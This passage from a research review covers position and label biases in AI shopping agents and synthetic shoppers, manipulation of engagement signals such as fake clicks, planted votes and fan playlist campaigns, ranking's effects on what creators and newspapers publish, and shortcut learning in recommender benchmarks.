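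Asking the agents not to let position influence them reduced its effect slightly. With screenshots, the top-row effect (in log-odds) fell from 1.25 to 1.04 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 1.08 to 0.98 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.66 to 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding that the user was price-sensitive reduced it further, to about 0.6 for Claude and GPT-4.1, and gave Gemini a slight preference for the bottom row. This suggests that giving an agent a specific criterion reduces position bias more than telling it to ignore position.

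The original request gave the agents very little information, which may have let position influence their choices more. Some agents also missed small differences between products. When one of eight otherwise identical products was rated 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 failed 15% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it.

During the project, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had leaned slightly towards the bottom row (−0.07 in log-odds), while the new version clearly favoured the top (0.59). The most popular product changed in several categories, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, although the products were the same. Gemini's preference for the top row also grew between August and September without a new release. The other two models stayed about the same.

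#### Badges and rewritten titles

Labels on a listing also affected the agents' choices. For a product with a 10% chance of being selected, a randomly assigned "Overall Pick" badge raised that chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it from 10% to 8% or 9%.

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether a seller could gain sales by rewriting a product's title. For one product per category, they gave GPT-4.1 the product's features, a screenshot of the page and the sales of its competitors, and asked for a more appealing title without invented features. They then compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it, using the same random placements. The average gain in market share was 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

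The edits made no statistically significant difference to share in three quarters of the 24 combinations of category and buyer, but a few gains were large. One mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its new title put the size, the material and the words "non-slip" and "waterproof" near the front. The same title gained 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and a statistically insignificant 2.0 with Gemini. Only one seller in each category made edits, so the gains might shrink if competitors also made edits.

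### Letters, shelves and images in 2026

A test that puts each of two products first equally often can hide the effect of order. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) note in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that a model that always takes the first option will choose each product exactly half the time in such a test, so it will look indifferent between them even though it may not have compared them at all. They had to leave one model, Llama-3.1-8B, out of their comparisons because position drove its choices. The paper appeared in October 2026, but its main model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

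*Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, November 2026) tested the newer models Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The paper is about synthetic shoppers, models that stand in for customers when a company tests a new package or shelf layout. If such a model picks the new package because of its position on the shelf, the company will draw the wrong conclusion about the package.

They generated images of a shelf unit with four shelves and three products on each, labelled with the letters A to L. Twelve arrangements put every product in every position exactly once. The letters ran in reading order, in reverse or at random, so that A was not always at the top left. This let the researchers split each choice into three effects:

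P(choice) ∝ exp(letter effect + position effect + product effect)

The following figures give the resulting odds. For example, 2.3 means that the letter A multiplied a product's odds of selection by 2.3, compared with an average letter in the same position:

| | Letter A | Top shelf rather than bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8.8 | 2.0 |
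| People choosing from shelf photographs | – | 1.1 |

Token bias was at least as strong as the shelf effect in all three models. It was much stronger in GPT-6 Luna, whose shelf effect is also the least certain. When the labels ran from M to X, M gained far less than A had, which shows that the models prefer the letter A itself rather than whichever label comes first.

The shelf effect was a preference for early input, much like the order effects in text, rather than a habit the models had picked up from human shoppers, who notice some shelves more than others. Kim and colleagues tested this by turning the images upside down while keeping the letters upright. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash then favoured the physical bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image. When the two models received each shelf as a separate image, in random order, they favoured whichever shelf came first.

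Both effects nearly disappeared when the prompt described a need that only one product met. The three models then chose that product on 90% to 96% of shelves, whatever its letter or position. They could read the bottom shelf about as well as the top one, so the bias arose when they chose between products rather than when they read the image. Kim and colleagues had the models answer without a reasoning step, and a model that reasons first might be less biased.

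Models can show order effects this large and still behave realistically overall. In a simulated shop, the three models filled baskets for real American households using their purchase records. The categories they chose appeared in 29.1% of each household's later trips on average, about the same as for a basket copied from one of its past trips (28.8%). A simple list based on the household's purchase rates did slightly better, at 30.7%.

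The shelf effect also varied with the task. When the models were asked which product a shopper would notice first, Qwen3.8-Flash picked one from the bottom of four shelves 14% of the time, and GPT-6 Luna 15%. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 24% of the time, close to the 25% that an even split would give, although it had the strongest preference for the top shelf in the other test.

Researchers who have measured the letter and position effects can remove them from the model's answers. Suppose two products stand in equally good positions, and Qwen3.8-Flash gives the one labelled A a probability of 30% and the one labelled F a probability of 20%. The letter A multiplies the odds by about 2.3 compared with an average letter such as F. Dividing 30% by 2.3 gives about 13%, which is below 20%, so the model favours the product labelled F once the letter effect is removed.

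Products in real photographs can't be rearranged, so Kim and colleagues painted them grey and recorded which letters the model chose when it had nothing to choose between. Using estimates of this bias from other photographs, they lowered the share of answers that went to the first letter from 37.3% to 10.0% for Qwen3.8-Flash, close to the 9.0% of an even split. The bias has to be measured separately for each model and type of image, and Gemini's reversal in 2025 suggests measuring it again after every update.

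## How can people gain exposure by acting on these signals?

When a recommender treats clicks, likes or watch time as evidence of interest, anyone who can produce more of them can gain exposure for an item without improving it. The feedback loop can then keep the item ahead after the manipulation stops. In the earlier example, the ranker sorts items by clicks, everyone looks at rank 1 and half of users look at rank 2. Suppose item A is first with a relevance of 0.3, and a worse item, C, is second with a relevance of 0.2. Per 1,000 displays, A gets 300 clicks and C gets 100. If C's seller adds 201 fake clicks, the ranker puts C first. In the next round, C gets 200 real clicks and A gets 150, so C stays first without more fake clicks. The two items now get 350 real clicks in total instead of 400, and the latest log contains no fake clicks to detect.

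Something similar happened by accident on a real short-video platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign that promoted certain content and was meant to weaken users' engagement loops. Users wanted the promoted content more than their ordinary behaviour had revealed. The recommender learned from their response, and its recommendations after the campaign reinforced those loops instead.

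Some people act on these signals through fraud, using fake accounts or paid clicks to imitate interest that nobody has. Others use ordinary optimisation, changing the item or its packaging so that real people, or the AI shopping agents discussed in the previous section, respond in ways that bring exposure. In collective action, real users coordinate what they click, save or play to promote something they want others to see. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, a creator who begs for likes gets them from real people, but those likes are weak evidence about the post. X treats this as abuse, at least where money is involved. It uses its AI system Grok to remove accounts from its revenue-sharing programme if they solicit engagement, according to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026).

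### One early vote

A planted vote can gain support for an item by influencing the people who see it. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this on a social news website where users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave new comments an up-vote, a down-vote or, as a control, no vote.

The up-vote raised the likelihood of further positive ratings by 32% and final scores by 25%. The down-vote had no lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some people added negative ratings while others corrected the down-vote, and the two responses cancelled out in the long run. On this evidence, a fake up-vote helps an item more than a fake down-vote hurts a rival.

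The planted votes could have worked by attracting people who vote positively anyway, or by changing how people voted. The researchers observed the same users repeatedly, so they could compare these explanations. Taylor reports that the planted votes drew attention and led to more voting, but there was little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter. The proportion of up-votes changed within groups of users, so he concludes that a change of opinion was at least part of the cause.

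This makes the damage difficult to undo, because a platform that deleted the planted vote would leave in place the later votes, which came from real people. Bought likes can also affect what readers believe, as well as how the model ranks a post. *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation* (2020) found that people using a simulated news feed were more vulnerable to low-credibility content when they could see how many likes and shares it had.

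### Bought likes and followers

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence regularly buys fake engagement to find out whether platforms remove it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, by Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, covers the latest test, which ran from September to November 2025 on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, VKontakte, X and Bluesky. The buyers created non-political posts for the test and paid for engagement with them (Small Wars Journal, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026).

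Researchers bought more than 100,000 fake interactions from more than 30,000 accounts for about €252, according to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*. Four weeks later, most of the fake accounts and engagement were still active on most of the platforms. The Russian network VKontakte did best, removing 96% of the fake accounts the researchers had identified.

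In the 2019 test, NATO StratCom COE paid €300 for about 54,000 comments, likes, views and followers, and four in five were still online after four weeks. The price per thousand fell from about €5.50 in 2019 to €2.50 in 2025, though the mix of purchases may have changed. If clicks cost the same as the interactions bought in 2025, the 201 fake clicks that put item C on top would cost about 50 cents.

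These tests show that fake engagement is cheap and often stays up, but they did not measure how much exposure it produces. A platform could leave a fake like visible but give it no weight in the ranking. It could also remove a like after a month, when the post had already reached most of its audience. A better test would be to buy engagement for a random half of a set of similar posts and count the real people who saw each one, much as Muchnik and colleagues did with votes.

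The platforms' own figures do not fill this gap. In *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль*, Antipov (2026) reports that TikTok bans about a million bots a day and removes fake likes and spam by the billion, but complains that there is almost no precise data on what influence operations achieve. In *LinkedIn increases push against inauthentic activity*, Hutchinson (2026) finds from the company's EU transparency reports that LinkedIn has stepped up its work against "AI slop" (low-quality generated content) while its number of active users in the EU has stayed flat. A count of removals leaves out everything the platform missed, so a higher count can mean better detection or more fakes.

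### Fans who add one song to their playlists

Fans can work together to promote an artist without using fake accounts. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested how much exposure fans could gain for a little-known artist by each adding the same new song to a playlist they control. The fans change nothing else, so their playlists remain pleasant to listen to. The important choice is where in the playlist they put the song.

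#### Why placement matters

Streaming services use models that recommend songs to continue a playlist. During training, such a model repeatedly splits real playlists into an opening and a continuation, and learns which songs tend to follow which openings. It learns an embedding for each song and each opening, and recommends the songs whose embeddings best match the opening's. The songs that come before a new song in playlists therefore determine which openings the model learns to associate with it.

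The model recommends only a fixed number of songs for each opening, so a song that falls just short for a thousand different openings is never recommended. If the same effort instead gets it into the recommended songs for ten openings, it appears whenever somebody's playlist resembles one of those.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tried two ways of using this threshold. One is to concentrate the fans' placements on a few common kinds of opening, where together they can compete with established songs. The other is to use openings that are rare in the training data, where the model has so little evidence that a single placement may be enough.

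#### What the fans gained

The experiment used a publicly released version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users. The researchers trained it on a million Spotify playlists that US users created between 2010 and 2017, with an average of 66 songs each. They chose the "fans" at random from the owners of these playlists. They added a song that was not in the data, retrained the model, and counted how often it recommended the song for 10,000 playlists held out from training. They repeated this five times with different random choices.

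The main measure is amplification, the share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song divided by the share of training playlists that the fans altered. An amplification of 1 means the model recommends the song as often as it occurs in the data. With as few as 60 altered playlists, or about 0.006% of the data, amplification was as high as 25. An average song that is equally rare has an amplification of about 0.6, so the fans' song got about 40 times as many recommendations.

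The absolute numbers are less dramatic. An amplification of 25 with 0.006% of the playlists means that the model recommended the song for about 0.15% of test playlists. These are the averages for somewhat larger groups, where "chosen" refers to the strategy of using rare openings and the last column is amplification multiplied by the group's share:

| Share of playlists altered | Amplification, random placement | Amplification, chosen placement | Test playlists that got the song, chosen placement |
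|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Putting the song at the same early position in every playlist achieved almost nothing. Random placement gave erratic results, and for groups with 0.1% of playlists, the standard deviation across the five runs was larger than the average. For groups with about 2% of playlists, concentrating on common openings worked better. It reached an amplification of 10, meaning the song was recommended for about a fifth of test playlists. A typical song that occurs this often has an amplification of 1.8.

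#### Who lost recommendations

Every time the system recommends the promoted song, it leaves out another song. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that the losses spread across songs of all levels of popularity, and no other song lost nearly as much as the promoted one gained. Even when the fans had more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the promoted song's recommendations replaced a song that would have suited the listener. The model's overall accuracy hardly changed, and the fans' own recommendations were as good as before.

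Without any intervention, the model gave 80% of its recommendations to 10% of artists, so the researchers see such tactics as a way for unknown musicians to get heard. But they warn that stars, or one person who controls many playlists, could use the same method. The method doesn't require real fans, so someone selling fake accounts could offer it as a service.

#### What a platform could do

Checking for fake accounts would not help against real fans who each add one song. Manipulation is also hard to detect from a song's sudden appearance in many playlists, because a genuine hit looks the same. Keeping the training data secret would achieve little, since a group with 1% of the playlists used public play counts to get more than 85% of the amplification it could have had with full information.

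Stopping the model's training early defeated the strategy for rare openings, which had an amplification of 0.02 after one pass through the data, compared with 16.4 after the usual 18. But the strategy works because the model has learned the patterns in people's playlists, and a model that hasn't learned them is not much use as a recommender. Changing other training settings left the fans with a large advantage over random placement. A more promising approach is for the platform to give new songs some exposure itself, as in the exploration methods described earlier, so that fans have less reason to organise.

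A platform may not want to prevent all collective action. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, analyse a game in which users jointly engage with an item that the recommender would otherwise suppress. They prove that, under common assumptions about the recommender's objective, a strategy that works for the users also benefits the recommender. Competition between groups may limit the gains. In experiments with classifiers and recommenders, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that one group's effect could fall by as much as 75% when a second group acted at the same time.

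The playlist experiment used only stored data and one round of retraining, so it can't show whether listeners would have played the song or skipped it. A system that learns from skips might soon drop the song if listeners skipped it, but if they liked it, the feedback loop could make the gain much larger than 0.15% of playlists. Real fans also have more similar tastes than the random group in the experiment, so their playlists might cover fewer kinds of opening.

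### Does ranking change what people make?

Creators who don't buy likes still adapt to what they think ranks well. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews studies in which some creators believed that algorithms favour provocative posts and even toxic comments, and adjusted their work accordingly. Users see the resulting posts even if those beliefs are wrong.

The effect on content quality depends on what the ranking measures. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which creators have no reason to make an effort, and quality collapses, if the platform matches viewers to their favourite category regardless of quality. If the platform instead shows only items above a minimum quality, able creators do just enough to meet that minimum and the others drop out.

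Real platforms can't observe quality directly. *After One-Click Video* (2026) considers a platform that shows each new video to a trial audience and promotes those that do well. The trial mostly measures the cover and the first three seconds, so producers can pass by improving only those. In a toy simulation, the amount of new content triples, and all the added videos are mass-produced to just pass the trial. Good content then makes up only about 7% of the top pool. That figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, but in both models creators supply just enough of whatever the threshold measures.

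#### The argument from supply

Clementson (2026) applies this reasoning to misinformation in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. He argues that ranking rewards some messages, teaches posters what spreads, and gradually changes the information available to everybody. He starts from two experiments with seemingly contradictory results. Changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. But in a 2023 experiment on X, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that seven weeks of the algorithmic feed, compared with a chronological one, increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction.

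Both experiments varied which feed viewers saw, but both groups of viewers drew on the same stock of posts. If ranking had changed what people posted, the change would have reached both groups, and comparing them would have missed it. Törnberg (2026), in *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, similarly argues that exposure studies overlook how competition for attention disciplines politicians and journalists. This explains how a null result could be compatible with an effect on what people produce, but evidence for that effect has to come from studying the producers.

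*Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) compares the online and print headlines of the same articles in major US newspapers. On July 19, 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content. In the following three weeks, average views of news posts fell by about 27%, but the share of viewers who engaged did not change significantly, so readers' tastes had apparently stayed the same. The newspapers posted as often as before and with the same emotional tone, but the gap in partisan slant between their online and print headlines on political stories shrank by about 40%.

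Shen also built a model of readers, the platform and newspapers, which attributes about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online to the algorithm. This estimate is less certain than the change in headlines. The measure of slant counts phrases typical of one party in Congress, and it can be crude. For example, an online headline about repealing "the Affordable Care Act" scored −7.17, well to the left, while its print version about dismantling "the Care Act" scored 0. Shen's regressions also show that, after the announcement, online headlines became more slanted for stories with slanted print headlines, relative to other stories. This is more consistent with editors rewriting headlines less for Facebook than with a general move towards neutral language.

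Ranking can also broaden what newspapers publish. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) examined German newspapers after Facebook changed its feed in December 2013 and August 2014 to give quality news more exposure. Each newspaper's posts became about half a standard deviation less concentrated on a few political viewpoints.

#### Audiences as the cause

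The hardest objection to answer is that creators would respond to their audience under any ranking. Munger, a political scientist, argues that audience feedback to producers is by far the largest effect, and that social media companies like people to believe in the power of their algorithms because the companies sell advertising. A creator who sees that angry posts get more likes will write more of them, even for a chronological feed. Evidence on audience demand also supports the objection. Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* cites research that attributes the viewing of extreme content mainly to users' own choices, including a finding that only 0.4% of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels.

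Shen's results partly answer this objection, since headlines changed while readers' engagement per view did not. But the newspapers' total likes and comments must have fallen along with their views, and editors may have been reacting to that. The two explanations are hard to separate because ranking determines how many people see a post and can give feedback. Changes in ranking can probably alter what newspapers post within weeks, but it is unclear how much of the effect comes through audience feedback. The case is weaker for misinformation because neither Shen nor Garz and Szucs measured false stories. The amount of misinformation that reaches people may also be small, since *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) found that the average user saw relatively little from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and that exposure was highly concentrated.

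## How can one tell whether a model has learned interest or a shortcut?

Engineers usually compare recommenders by hiding part of the log and scoring each model on how well it predicts what people did in the hidden part. But an earlier system chose what people saw there too, so a model that imitates that system scores well whether or not it has learned anything about interest.

Suppose a log always shows the better of two items at rank 1. Everyone looks at rank 1 and half of users look at rank 2. The items have relevances of 0.5 and 0.3, so their click rates are 50% and 15%. A model that memorises these rates puts the items in the right order and predicts held-out clicks from that log as well as any model could. If someone reverses the list, the true click rates become 25% and 30%, but the model still predicts 50% and 15%.

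A model that has learned a shortcut can still do well on both standard measures, click prediction and nDCG, when the ranker that collected the data was already good (Deffayet, Hager and colleagues, 2023, *An Offline Metric for the Debiasedness of Click Models*). *Evaluating the Robustness of Click Models to Policy Distributional Shift* (Deffayet, Renders and de Rijke, 2023) questions these measures' assumption that the same ranking policy produced the training and test data. Holding out a random part of the log for testing doesn't help, because a random sample can keep the log's popularity bias (*Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering*, 2026).

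### Predicting the next exercise

Online courses are an extreme case because teachers and software decide much of what learners do next. *Learning the Platform, Not the Learner* (Jdidou, 2026) used eight public datasets from five platforms to measure how well a recommender can score there by imitation alone. Each method ranked the activities a learner had not yet done, and its nDCG was higher the closer to the top it placed the one she did next.

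Four of the methods were structural predictors, which know nothing about the learner except her last activity. They rank activities by one of the following:

- overall popularity
- the usual course order
- membership of the same problem set or topic as the last activity
- transitions, meaning how often each activity came straight after the last one among all learners

If 700 of 1,000 learners went from exercise A to exercise B, the transition method puts B first for everyone who has just finished A. It is right 70% of the time, whether the learners wanted B or a teacher assigned it. Jdidou compared these four with ten personalised recommenders that use more of the learner's history, using two quantities:

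lift over structure = a recommender's score − the best structural score

structural share = the best structural score / the best score of any method

On Junyi Academy, a mathematics platform, the transitions method, which gives the same ranking to everyone with the same last exercise, scored 0.488. The best personalised method, SASRec, scored 0.535. The lift is 0.047 and the structural share is 0.488/0.535, or 0.91, so SASRec's score alone is weak evidence that it has modelled individual learners well.

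These are the results for all eight datasets, with small mismatches due to rounding:

| Dataset | Best structural score | Best personalised score | Lift | Structural share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.083 | 0.078 | −0.005 | 1.00 |
| ASSISTments 2012 | 0.276 | 0.256 | −0.020 | 1.00 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.420 | 0.522 | +0.102 | 0.81 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.713 | 0.728 | +0.015 | 0.98 |
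| EdNet | 0.035 | 0.042 | +0.007 | 0.82 |
| Junyi | 0.488 | 0.535 | +0.047 | 0.91 |
| Eedi | 0.558 | 0.559 | +0.001 | 1.00 |
| An open online course | 0.692 | 0.780 | +0.088 | 0.89 |

The median structural share was 0.95. Personalisation gave a significant gain on five datasets and a significant loss on ASSISTments 2012. On Eedi, the main training run showed no gain, but three further runs did. Transitions were the best structural method on seven datasets, and without them the median share fell to 0.45. The shortcut therefore consists mostly of the paths learners typically follow, rather than the syllabus as written.

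A high structural share doesn't prove that a model has learned only the platform's structure, because a learner's last activity is also evidence about what she needs. It helps to also break results down by who chose the next step, which Junyi's log records. SASRec scored 0.726 against 0.649 for the best structural method when the platform suggested the exercise, and 0.292 against 0.264 when the learner chose it. Both scores may be lower for free choices simply because those are harder to predict. But if personalised methods had learned what people want, we would expect their advantage to be largest on these steps. It was smaller in absolute terms (0.028 against 0.077) and about the same in relative terms.

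Two methods that try to choose exercises of suitable difficulty did worse on nearly every dataset than simply recommending popular exercises. One of them used a neural network that was better than the other method at predicting whether learners would pass, but this didn't help. The test counts any recommendation that differs from what the platform did as an error, so it can't show whether these recommendations would have taught people more.

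#### Language models and easy wrong answers

Jdidou also tested whether four Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, could pick out a learner's next activity from a list of 20. In an early version with lettered options, the smallest model chose the same letter in 84% of the Eedi cases, an example of the token bias described earlier. The final version drops the letters and scores each activity by how much the learner's history raises the probability the model gives to the activity's name.

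The other 19 activities were either random or plausible, meaning that transitions or the course structure ranked them highly. This table gives the share of cases in which each method put the right activity first, where guessing would give 0.05. Word matching ranks activities by how many words their names share with the name of the last one:

| Method | ASSISTments 2009, random | ASSISTments 2009, plausible | Junyi, random | Junyi, plausible |
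|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.594 | 0.064 | 0.568 | 0.177 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.650 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.165 |
| Transitions | 0.323 | 0.040 | 0.745 | 0.430 |
| SASRec | 0.590 | 0.050 | 0.795 | 0.465 |

With random alternatives, the right answer is often the only one on the same topic as the last exercise, so a model can find it just by recognising the topic. The plausible alternatives remove this clue. They also put the transition method at a disadvantage, because its own top choices are among the wrong answers, but it still did far better than the language model on Junyi. The 7-billion-parameter model was not consistently better than the 0.5-billion one. All four are small models from 2024, so larger ones may do better, but a high score against random alternatives would still be weak evidence that they had learned more than the topic.

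#### When the right answer is known

Real logs don't record what a learner needed, so Jdidou simulated a course in which this is known. The course has ten units of ten activities, and each of 3,000 learners is weak in three units. At each step, there is a set probability that the platform chooses the next activity, mostly following the course order. Otherwise, the learner picks a new activity from one of her weak units. A method's true usefulness is the share of its top ten recommendations that are new activities from the learner's weak units.

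One of the 11 methods in the comparison is given every learner's weak units and recommends only from them, so its usefulness is always 100%. When the platform decided three quarters of the steps, this method ranked seventh by nDCG. SASRec and transitions took the first two places, although only 40% and 37% of their recommendations were useful. When learners made all the choices, SASRec's recommendations were 100% useful, so whether it learned learners' needs or the platform's habits depended on the log it was trained on.

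Jdidou then tried giving more weight to steps that the structure doesn't predict. The weight of a test step is:

weight = 1 / max(p, 0.01)

Here p is the share of training learners who made the same move from the last activity. Suppose nine of ten test steps have p = 0.9 and the tenth has p = 0.1. A method that imitates the platform gets only the nine common steps right, for a plain score of 0.9. A second method gets four of the nine and the unusual one, for a plain score of 0.5. Weighting each step by 1/p gives the nine common steps a total weight of 10, the same as the unusual step alone. The first method then scores 10/20, or 0.5, and the second scores 14.4/20, or 0.72.

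This table shows how well each kind of score reflected true usefulness in the simulation. The agreement columns give Kendall's τ between the ranking of methods by score and their ranking by usefulness:

| Steps decided by the platform | Structural share | Needs-based method's rank, plain | Needs-based method's rank, weighted | Agreement, plain | Agreement, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53 | 3 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
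| 25% | 0.77 | 5 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 7 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 0.99 | 7 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 10 | 7 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Weighting restored much of the link with usefulness until the platform decided 90% of steps, which left too few others. A structural share needs careful reading. In the first row it was 0.53 even though the platform decided no steps, presumably because the last activity reveals one of the learner's weak units.

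The simulation assumes that learners always choose what they need, but real learners may choose what is easy. On the eight real datasets, weighting reduced the median structural share from 0.95 to 0.66, and the best personalised method beat the best structural one on seven of them. So these models had learned something about individuals that was mostly not visible in the unweighted scores. However, the weights come from the transition method's own predictions, which biases the comparison against that method, and an unusual step may be a stray click rather than a real choice.

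### Shortcuts in standard benchmarks

Simple methods also do well on benchmarks from shops and entertainment sites. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation*, built a recommender that needs no training and uses only a person's last one or two items. It links each item to the items that directly followed it in the training data, then collects candidates within a few links of the person's latest items. It ranks the candidates by how similar their descriptions are to those of the latest items, with a bonus for candidates that often came directly after them.

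This heuristic ranked first or second on 10 of 14 datasets, against methods that included recent generative recommenders. On Amazon's sports and CD datasets, its nDCG was 38% and 44% higher than the best competing method's. Han and colleagues surveyed 94 recent papers on generative recommendation and found that 87% used Amazon review data, so many claims of progress rest on benchmarks of this kind.

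Three properties can make a dataset easy in this way. Each item may be followed by only a few different items, as in the beauty dataset, where the average is 9.5 out of 12,101 products. Consecutive items may have similar descriptions. Older history may also add little. On the beauty data, SASRec's nDCG was 0.0331 with the full history and 0.0333 with only the last item. On MovieLens-1M, where films have 79 successors on average and older history matters more, the heuristic scored 0.094 and SASRec 0.142. The heuristic also did worse than learned models on Yelp reviews and on MIND, a news dataset.

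Han and colleagues caution that their results do not mean modern recommenders are ineffective. In the two datasets they examined case by case, the heuristic and the learned models often succeeded on different cases, and the learned models did better when the next item was more than three steps away from the last one. A recent purchase can also be good evidence of interest, since someone who has just bought a tent may well want a sleeping bag. The heuristic's success therefore shows that a method can score well on these benchmarks with very little knowledge of the user, but establishing that the learned models rely on placement requires tests that change or measure placement directly.

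### Moving one item through every position

One such test is a position sweep, like the MovieLens experiment that moved a single item through all 25 input positions. Zhang and colleagues found that order-invariant attention reduced the range in that experiment from 3.1 places to 0.06. The range was 0.71 for a ranker built on T5, a language model whose encoder reads the list in both directions, though that ranker was also trained differently. A sweep shows which positions help an item, unlike a check of how well rankings agree after reshuffling.

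The average curve may be flat even when position affects individual items, because some may gain from coming early and others from coming late. A sweep also detects only the influence of the current input order. The model that learned to overrate a shop's own brand from the old ranker's placements would overrate it at every input position, so it could pass a sweep.

### Testing on randomly chosen items

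To check whether a model has inherited the old ranker's preferences, engineers can test it on items shown to users at random. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes such data, which Kuaishou collected in 2022. Whenever the app produced a list of videos for a selected user, it had a fixed chance of replacing one with a random video from a pool of 7,583. The published data contain 1,186,059 of these random displays to 27,285 users, who did not know about the test. Earlier datasets of this kind had limitations such as containing only a few thousand ratings, covering only 80 items or leaving out user identities.

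*When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used this dataset to compare ordinary and random displays for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 34% of a video in ordinary displays and 13% in random ones. Nearly three quarters of the average gap between category means came from people watching the same videos for longer in ordinary displays, rather than from the recommender showing some videos more often than others.

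Part of that gap probably arises because the recommender shows each video to people who are likely to enjoy it. Some could come from better placement, but the data do not record a video's position in the list, so nobody can separate the two effects. The order of the categories changed less than the level, with a correlation of 0.78 between the two rankings and seven of the top ten categories in common. An ordinary log can therefore greatly overstate how much people like an average video and still rank categories in roughly the right order.

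Few people may want a video picked at random, so these data are a weak test of how a model orders several good candidates. *ACT* (2025) describes a system that addresses this. On a small fraction of requests, it picks two items at random from those the retrieval stage has proposed and shows them in prominent positions. Engineers can then calculate how a new ranker would perform if it chose between the two.

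Data from randomised traffic can predict live results well. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) used randomised search traffic to estimate how a different policy would perform, then compared the estimates with that policy's actual results over the same period. The estimates matched closely when each observation was weighted by the inverse of the probability of the system's choice, but the errors were much larger without these weights.

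However, the randomisation has to cover the factor being tested. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports a field experiment that varied which listings people saw on a platform for short-term work, but not their order. People were about ten percentage points less likely to save the sixteenth listing as a favourite than the first. Because the platform's ranking still set the order, this drop combines the effect of position with differences between the listings. Similarly, showing videos at random doesn't change their lengths or titles, so a model that favours long videos could still score well on predicted watch time.

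### Measuring what the scores reveal about exposure

If a model has learned to imitate the old ranker, its scores should agree with the old scores more than relevance can explain. Deffayet, Hager and colleagues measure this leftover agreement with conditional mutual information, which here is how much knowing the old scores reduces uncertainty about the model's scores when human judgements of relevance are already known. For two equally relevant documents, a model with no leftover agreement should be no more likely to keep the old ranker's order than to reverse it.

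A click model provably must pass this test if its predictions are to stay the same whichever ranker supplied its training data. In experiments with partly simulated data, the measure helped select better models than click prediction and nDCG alone. Its main drawback is that it needs human relevance judgements, which are costly and may differ from what users want.

Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, propose a measure that doesn't need these judgements. It builds on earlier work such as *InfoRank* (2024), which reduces the information that a model's estimates of relevance and of observation share. Gong and colleagues calculate how much a score reveals about whether users saw an item:

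leakage = H(seen | context, rank) − H(seen | score, context, rank)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, here in nats. Suppose users see half of the items in some context and rank, so entropy is 0.693. If knowing the score changes the probability of being seen to 90% for half of the items and 10% for the rest, entropy falls to 0.325 and the leakage is 0.368 nats. Gong and colleagues added a penalty for leakage to the training objective and reduced it to about 0.02 nats in one test. In this example, 0.02 nats would mean probabilities of 60% and 40%, so the difference can be noticeable even when leakage is small.

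The evidence comes entirely from simulated clicks, and the measure relies on a second model that estimates the probability of being seen. In the simulation, where the true probabilities were known, its estimates were off by an average of 0.237 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a low reading could mean either that little information leaks or that the second model fails to detect it. The definition also fails to capture bias in a score that depends only on the listed context. Such a score can't add information once that context is known, so its exact leakage is zero however biased it is, and any positive reading would come from errors in the estimated probabilities. For now, the measure seems more useful for comparing versions of one system than for certifying that a model is free of bias.

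### Predicting which items get exposure

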